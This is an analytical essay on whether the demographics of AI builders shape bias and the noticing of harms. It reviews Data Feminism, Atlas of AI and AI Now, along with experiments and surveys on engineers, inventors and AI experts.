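D'Ignazio and Klein's main example is childbirth. Black women in the United States are more than three times as likely as white women to die from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth. Yet in 2018 *USA Today* found that the country had no national system for tracking complications, although it had one for hip replacements. ProPublica tried to name the estimated 700 to 900 American women who died from these causes in 2016, but had identified only 140 by 2019. In Mexico, María Salguero, working alone and unpaid, had recorded more than 5,000 gender-related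 killings of women and girls.

D'Ignazio and Klein presented missing datasets as one effect of the privilege hazard. That may be part of the explanation, but their own examples point to other causes. The retailer Target used purchases of about 25 products to estimate which customers were pregnant, because expectant parents often become loyal shoppers. D'Ignazio and Klein observed that knowing who is pregnant is profitable, while counting who dies in childbirth is not. A marketing department made up entirely of mothers would have the same incentive. In Mexico, a special government commission produced fourteen volumes of information on the killings in Ciudad Juárez, but officials who knew about the harm failed to stop it, and deaths continued to rise.

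Collecting more data can also hurt the people it describes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used a model to predict child abuse from records of public services such as drug treatment and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Richer parents pay for private treatment and leave fewer records, so the model was more likely to flag poor parents. D'Ignazio and Klein call this dilemma the "paradox of exposure", because the people who could gain most from being counted may also be most endangered by it.

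### Can privileged people see these harms?

D'Ignazio and Klein first wrote that the most privileged people are "poorly equipped to recognize instances of oppression". They soon stated this thesis more strongly, writing that the white men who design these systems "lack the ability to detect harms and biases" after the systems are released.

The stronger version is hard to defend, and they did not hold to it consistently. They suggested that training Google's male engineers in structural oppression might make the men's overrepresentation slightly less of a problem, which assumes the men can learn. They also counted themselves among the privileged, yet wrote knowledgeably about the deaths of Black mothers by relying on Black women's accounts and other people's research. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim, that privileged people are less likely to notice certain harms unprompted.

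Both versions rest on standpoint theory, the feminist view that social position affects what a person can know, and that marginalised positions can reveal what others miss. Nancy Hartsock developed it in 1983 from Marx's idea that workers can understand capitalism better than its owners do. Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as servants in white households. They saw the families from the inside without belonging to them, so they noticed things that neither the families nor complete outsiders would.

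A common objection is that the theory treats members of a group as if they were alike. The philosopher Elizabeth Spelman argued in 1988 that feminists who wrote about women's experience had often described the experience of white middle-class women. Dividing women into smaller groups helps, but people within each group still disagree. Someone can also suffer an injustice without recognising it as one.

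Standpoint theorists reply that nobody acquires a standpoint just by belonging to a group. Hartsock called it an achievement that people reach by struggling together against their situation and thinking about its causes. The philosopher Alison Wylie argued in 2003 that the theory need not assume that all women share an essence or that oppressed people automatically know better. She held that oppressed people's position gives them access to evidence that others tend to lack, and that how much this matters depends on the question.

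This reply is convincing, but it weakens the case for diverse hiring as a remedy. A company that hires more Black women gains people who are more likely to have the relevant experience, but they may not share a political view of it. The Google workers who opposed Kay Coles James's appointment understood this. White men can also learn from what others have worked out. The case for diverse hiring therefore rests on a claim about probabilities, which experiments on teams can test.

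D'Ignazio and Klein did not think hiring was enough either. They called fair representation in datasets and workforces "window dressing" unless the institutions that produce biased results also change. CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up, needed more African faces for its software, so it made a deal with Zimbabwe's government, which supplied the faces in return for a national face database and surveillance equipment. The deal might make the software more accurate for Zimbabweans, but it would also help a government with a dismal human rights record watch them. D'Ignazio and Klein preferred Buolamwini's approach because she combined her audit with poems, public talks and advice on legislation, and called for a moratorium on police use of facial analysis.

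### Atlas of AI

In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) centred her explanation on institutions. She described AI as "an extractive industry" that takes minerals, labour and data from people who see little of the profit, and that classifies people on behalf of companies and states.

Crawford began at a lithium mine in Silver Peak, Nevada, because lithium is used in the batteries of phones, laptops and data centre backup systems. On labour, she described poorly paid workers who label training data, and Amazon warehouse staff in Minnesota who tried to negotiate over their conditions. She reported that the company would discuss anything except "the rate", the pace of work set by its head office in Seattle. On data, she pointed to the photographs and posts that companies gather online without asking the people who made them. In Michigan, state officials used a system that treated almost any discrepancy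 in a person's records as possible evidence of unemployment fraud. It wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people, and the penalties were up to four times what they supposedly owed.

Crawford's chapter on classification discusses IBM's response to *Gender Shades*. IBM took a million photographs from Flickr, measured distances between facial features and paid online workers to label each face as male or female. It removed faces that seemed to fit neither label. She compared this work to that of Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century American physician who filled skulls with lead shot to measure their volume and used the results to rank races. More accurate measurements, she argued, would not have made Morton's project acceptable.

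Crawford relied on the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who accused Morton of unconsciously distorting his figures. She wrote that Gould had reweighed the skulls, but he only reanalysed Morton's numbers. In 2011, Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured about 300 of the skulls and found Morton's measurements largely accurate. Their finding helps Crawford's argument because it shows that someone can use accurate measurements to support a racist theory.

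Crawford went too far, however, when she called bias "a feature of classification itself". Buolamwini and Gebru had to classify people by sex and skin type to reveal the companies' errors, although they acknowledged that using only two sexes was crude. The purpose of a classification and the power of the people who use it matter more than the act of classifying.

Crawford still called AI's chief designers "a small and homogenous group of people", but most of her examples don't depend on that claim. A more diverse Amazon would still profit from fast warehouse work, and a more diverse team of engineers would still need lithium. The builders' identity matters most where designers choose categories, since a transgender engineer at IBM might well have objected to the two gender labels. Crawford also changed her criticism of people who fear superintelligence. In 2016 she pointed to their wealth,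 race and sex, but in 2021 she argued that they and AI's enthusiasts both treat technology as the source of power and ignore the economic forces behind it.

Reviewers praised the scope of *Atlas of AI*. Crawford's website quotes Michael Spezio, who called the book a "timely and urgent contribution" in *Science*. Commonweal compared its call for justice to Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment. *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a HASTAC review of the final chapter, welcomed its attack on hype and the supposed inevitability of AI.

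That scope is also a weakness. Crawford used "AI" to mean an industrial formation that includes politics, labour, culture and capital, a definition so broad that almost any harm in the electronics industry counts as a harm of AI. One of her examples is lithium, but a Tesla Model S needs about 138 pounds of it for its battery whether or not the car contains any AI. She also wrote that AI is "invariably designed to amplify and reproduce" existing power, but incompetence seems to explain at least part of the Michigan case, in which the state's fraud-detection system cost far more than it saved and its victims sued successfully.

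Crawford also gets some details wrong. She listed Amazon as one of the three companies tested in *Gender Shades*, but the third was Face++. She wrote that Amazon's hiring tool was trained on employees' résumés, although Reuters had reported that the résumés came from applicants. Her best-known line is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". The claim that AI is not intelligent has become harder to defend, but her account of mines and warehouses does not depend on it.

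### From who builds AI to who owns it

Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) moved in a similar direction in *Data Feminism for AI*. They wrote that in 2020 they had not yet had to deal with the near-total "capture" of AI research by corporations, and they now wanted any study of power in AI to include economic power. One of their examples was software that screens tenants using eviction, arrest and credit records. Landlords can buy detailed information about tenants, who have no comparable way to find out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs.

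Klein and D'Ignazio tentatively proposed two more principles, on the environment and consent. They noted that Google had used 5.6 billion gallons of water in a year, a rise of 20 per cent, and argued that AI's environmental harms fall mostly on people in poorer countries while its benefits go mostly to people in rich ones. The consent principle covers fake pornographic images of real women and companies that train models on people's work without permission. They cited a definition from Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, which requires consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Reversibility would be especially hard for AI companies to provide, because deleting a photograph from a dataset does not remove what a trained model has learned from it. Klein and D'Ignazio acknowledged that some feminists find consent too individual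 a standard, and suggested developing collective forms of it.

Klein and D'Ignazio kept the argument about demographics, contrasting powerful people who warn of future dangers with women, queer people and people of colour who point out present ones. But one of their examples suggests that noticing a harm is often not the main difficulty. Research teams led by Black women had found misogynistic, racist and pornographic material in LAION, a large collection of images and captions used to train AI. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, LAION's managers took note only when white researchers at Stanford repeated the work. The researchers' race may have mattered, but the Stanford team had also identified images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess, so LAION had a pressing legal reason to withdraw the data.

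D'Ignazio has also tried to give other people a say in how AI classifies the world. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), which she wrote with Gao, Cruxên and others, describes workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news reports of violence against women in several languages. Companies usually give such work to anonymous contractors and tell them which categories to use. In the workshops, the participants discussed the categories together. Hearing more perspectives improved the discussion, but the participants still needed enough agreement to produce a usable dataset. The researchers called this agreement a "tactical consensus".

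AI Now made the clearest shift from examining who builds AI to examining who owns it. Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote its 2019 report on the workforce, co-wrote *Confronting Tech Power* with Amba Kak in 2023. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) told people fighting corporate consolidation, economic injustice and authoritarianism that they would lose unless they took on the AI industry. A summary published by the Social Science Research Council says that AI "isn't just being used by us, it's being used on us". In the report, AI Now also revived Crawford's claim about distraction in a new form, arguing that talk of artificial general intelligence and of competition between nations hides the concentration of the market in a few companies.

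Ownership can explain better than demographics why nobody fixes a harm that everyone knows about, such as the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses. But it does not explain why face-analysis software failed darker-skinned women in particular, since the owners had no obvious reason to want a product that worked badly for those women. Explaining that failure still requires asking who chose the test photographs and what they thought to check.

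AI Now has continued to focus on companies and legislation. In November 2026 it issued a statement to Congress on a bill about affordability and jobs, and announced a guest report by Maroussia Lévesque on the corporate structure of AI companies and their accountability to their stated missions.

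## Does the makeup of a team change which harms it notices?

Arguments about diverse hiring in AI often treat three separate claims as one. The claims are that a team's makeup affects how biased its product is, which problems people choose to work on, and whether anyone notices a harm once the product is in use. The third is the closest to D'Ignazio and Klein's privilege hazard. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a woman might build a hiring tool just as biased as her male colleague's and still be quicker to notice that it rejects women.

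Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers can test the claim about products by giving different people the same task and comparing what they build. They can test the claim about choice of problems by comparing records of what people in the same field worked on. To test the claim about noticing, they need logs showing who found each fault, how long after release, and what the company did next. Companies have little reason to publish such logs, so researchers mostly ask developers what worries them, which is weaker evidence.

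### The same task for 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the claim about products. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of details found on a job application. Roughly four fifths were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each program then predicted the scores of 20,000 people whose real results the researchers knew from an international survey of adult skills, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

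The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions:

- **Flawed data.** The training data left people out in a way that was not random.
- **Representative data.** The training data had no such gaps.
- **Flawed data and a reminder.** The engineers also read a short, non-technical warning that algorithms can be biased.
- **Flawed data, a reminder and advice.** The engineers also received a jargon-free guide to correcting for the missing people.

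Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the experiment under a slightly different title, describing the flawed data as a "dataset of convenience" that was biased against women and contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. They planned to score every program on a representative population, so an engineer who corrected the flaw could expect a better grade or a bonus. They also ran the programs on pairs of candidates identical except for sex, to see whether sex alone changed the prediction.

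Flawed training data caused most of the bias. Engineers given better data also worked longer and responded more to rewards, and this effort accounted for about a third of the data's benefit. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical advice reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

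Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test is a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between gender and careers. The findings count against the idea that women, given the same data, will write fairer programs. They are much weaker evidence about Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5 per cent of the group, or some 20 people. The researchers' four-page summary gives no margins of error for these comparisons, so a modest difference between men and women remains possible.

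The experiment also left out the choice of data, which matters a great deal to Crawford's argument. The engineers had to use the data they received, whereas in a company somebody chooses it, as Amazon's developers did for their hiring tool. "Biased data" and "biased programmers" can therefore overlap as explanations, and the experiment could not show whether a more varied team would choose better data. The engineers also had a reason to look for the flaw, because their scores depended on a representative population. A company whose test data has the same gaps as its training data gives its staff no such reason.

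VentureBeat reported the study in December 2020, apparently under a headline saying that white men were "the worst at reducing AI bias". Those words are still in the article's web address, but a note at the top says the outlet corrected the headline and text after misinterpreting the paper. The paper ranked no group as worst, and only 28 per cent of the engineers were white, while 52 per cent were East Asian. The newer headline, which appears in We Count's *Study Finds Diversity in Data Science Teams Is Key*, calls diversity "key in reducing algorithmic bias". That also overstates the findings, since most of the improvement came from better data and the researchers found a different kind of benefit from mixing engineers.

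### How a mixed pair can do better

Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers from the same demographic group, especially those of the same gender, tended to make similar errors. If one man's program overrated a candidate, another man's was more likely to do so too. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy, even though neither was less biased than the other.

Suppose two programs are unbiased, which means that each one's errors average out to zero. Their errors have the same variance *v*, a measure of how widely they scatter, and a correlation *r*, which is 1 if the two programs always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If a company averages the two predictions, the variance of the error is

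(*v* + *v* + 2*rv*)/4 = *v*(1 + *r*)/2.

With *r* at 0.8 this is 0.9*v*, so the second program hardly helps. With *r* at 0.2 it is 0.6*v*. The table applies this to a test marked in points and also assumes that every program is biased, underrating women by five points. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | One program | Two similar programs (*r* = 0.8) | Two dissimilar programs (*r* = 0.2) |
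|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of random error | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Typical random error (standard deviation) | 10 points | 9.5 points | 7.7 points |
| Underrating of women | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Adding more programs of the same kind doesn't help much. For *n* programs the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which never falls below *rv*. In this example, two dissimilar programs do better than a hundred similar ones, whose variance would still be about 0.8*v*.

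The bottom row of the table is the important one for discrimination, because a bias that both programs share does not average out, however different their other errors are. Flawed training data tends to push every program that learns from it in the same direction, so mixing the engineers would leave most of that bias in place. It would make predictions more accurate, which is useful in a hiring tool, but more accurate predictions are not necessarily fair.

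The engineers in the experiment also worked alone, and the researchers combined their programs' predictions afterwards. A real team usually releases one program, and if its members defer to a senior colleague, they lose the benefit of having different ideas. But in a team discussion, one person may point out that the data includes too few women and persuade the others to fix it, which averaging predictions cannot do. Gender may also be a proxy for something else, such as a preference for certain methods. If so, a company could get some of the same gain by asking its engineers to try different approaches.

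### Who chooses the problem

The best evidence on which problems teams choose comes from medicine. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed the text of American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. Teams made up mostly of women were 18 per cent more likely to do so, according to *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021).

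Koning explained the method in *Too few women get to invent*, an article in The Conversation. The researchers ran the title, abstract and opening summary of 441,504 patents through software from the National Library of Medicine that labels the subject of a medical text, including whether it concerns women or men. Mostly male teams were more likely to write about "prostate" or "erectile" than "cervix" or "menopause". Women were more likely to aim an invention at women's particular needs even within narrow fields such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder that affects both sexes, so the difference is not only due to more women going into gynaecology.

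Koning and his colleagues estimated that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12 per cent. These figures imply that there were about 54,000 such patents, or roughly one in eight of those studied. Raising that share by 35 per cent gives about one in six, so most patents by all-female teams would still have been about something else. The estimate of 6,500 assumes that the missing women would have made the same choices as the women who did become inventors. Those women may have been unusual, since some probably entered the field to work on women's health.

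In an earlier paper, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (2020), Koning, Samila and Ferguson found that when women's share of the inventors in a research area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points, after allowing for differences between diseases, technologies and years. But this held only for teams led by women. Areas with more women in supporting roles produced no more of these patents than other areas. If the same is true of AI, hiring many women as data annotators and few as research leads would do little to change what companies study.

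Patents are a reasonable guide to AI insofar as inventors and AI researchers both often find research problems in their own lives, as Joy Buolamwini did when software failed to detect her face. Koning cites Linda Griffith, an MIT professor who has endometriosis and now studies it, and Patricia Bath, who invented a laser treatment for cataracts after noticing that Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to go blind.

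In other respects the comparison is weak. A treatment for women can make money for the patent's owner, so a company has reason to welcome the idea. An audit showing that a product fails some customers costs the company money and embarrasses it, so its managers may be less willing to allow one. Much AI research also appears in papers rather than patents, and Koning reported a smaller difference for published medical research, with women's discoveries 12 per cent more likely than men's to benefit women. Software can fairly easily identify patents that concern the cervix, but research on harm to marginalised people is much harder to define. A comparable study of AI would have to define such research, then compare papers led by men and women within the same subfield and at similar employers.

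### Who worries about bias?

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024 for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among the men, 63 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 36 per cent of the women.

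Pew Research Center also reported that female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias in AI's decisions, the misuse of personal data and people getting inaccurate information, but about as worried about job losses and impersonation. Half of the male experts thought that people who design AI take women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27 per cent of the female experts.

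This is roughly what one would expect from the privilege hazard, but a strong version of that idea does not fit the survey. Of the experts, 55 per cent were extremely or very concerned about bias, the same share as among the general public. Comparing men's and women's answers with the overall figures implies that only about a quarter of the experts were women. Even if all of those women were highly concerned, about two in five of the men must have been too. Many men in AI evidently know about the problem, though knowing about bias in general is easier than recognising it in one's own product. Among all the experts, 73 per cent said that designers take white adults' views into account at least somewhat well, while 27 per cent said the same of Black adults' views.

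One of Pew's follow-up interviews gives an example of the harder task. A Black expert asked an AI system for a picture of a Black family at a table and noticed that everyone in the results looked biracial. Someone less familiar with Black families might have seen nothing wrong. The survey can't show how common such differences are, because too few Black or Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report their answers separately. Its results also describe only the people who replied, because there is no reliable count of AI experts to weight them against.

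### From concern to action

In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) studied the intention to act, a step between worrying about bias and correcting it. They randomly gave 263 programmers in the United States one of two texts. One said that programmers share responsibility for making AI fair, while the other played down their influence over technology. The programmers then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups" from one to seven.

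The programmers who had read about their responsibility averaged 5.36, compared with 4.72 for the others. Almost all of the difference came from the half who were less committed to equality between social groups. They averaged 5.02 after reading about their responsibility and 3.71 after reading the other text, while the more egalitarian half averaged between 5.6 and 5.7 with either text.

Women in the study were more egalitarian than men, but the researchers found no sign that gender changed the text's effect. Only 59 women took part, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Still, the result suggests that a programmer's attitudes matter and that a manager can influence programmers' intentions without replacing the staff. It is unclear how long this influence lasts, because the participants had just read a text telling them what a good programmer does, and agreeing with it had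 no consequences for them.

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 people in software, not only in AI, about conduct at work. Of these, 123 said they had ethical concerns about their employer's products. Women, people of colour and disabled people tended to report more concerns. Women were also more likely than men to raise them with senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say that raising concerns had influenced the product.

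That last finding is surprising, because critics of the industry usually describe Black women as people whose warnings go unheard. The mix of respondents may explain it. The two largest groups were 62 white men from richer countries, the "Global North", and 61 Black women from the "Global South", and 72 of the respondents were South African. Race, sex and country overlapped too closely to separate their effects. Olson and colleagues suggested that South African firms consult their staff more widely, partly because of ubuntu, a philosophy that emphasises communal responsibility. Women and Black respondents were also more likely to say that their employers had discussed ethics when they joined, which also suggests a difference between workplaces. The survey provides little evidence about the only Black woman on a team in California, whose position is very different from that of a Black woman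 at a firm in Johannesburg.

Olson and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Jakesch and others, which found that women and Black people prioritized responsible AI more than other people did, and that people who build AI valued it less than the general public did. This fits Pew's results on women, but it too concerns what people value, not what they did about a particular fault.

Many of the developers who noticed a problem had little power over it. A quarter of those who answered said they could rarely or never intervene, and 27 per cent of those asked about influence said that speaking to senior colleagues rarely or never changed the product. The more often people spoke up, the more influence they reported. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether speaking up works or whether people stop doing it when nobody listens.

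The employer's priorities also mattered. Of the 22 people whose teams put release deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 whose teams put investors first. The numbers are small, but they suggest the same obstacle as the patents did. A developer who notices a fault also needs the authority to delay a release, or a manager willing to delay it.
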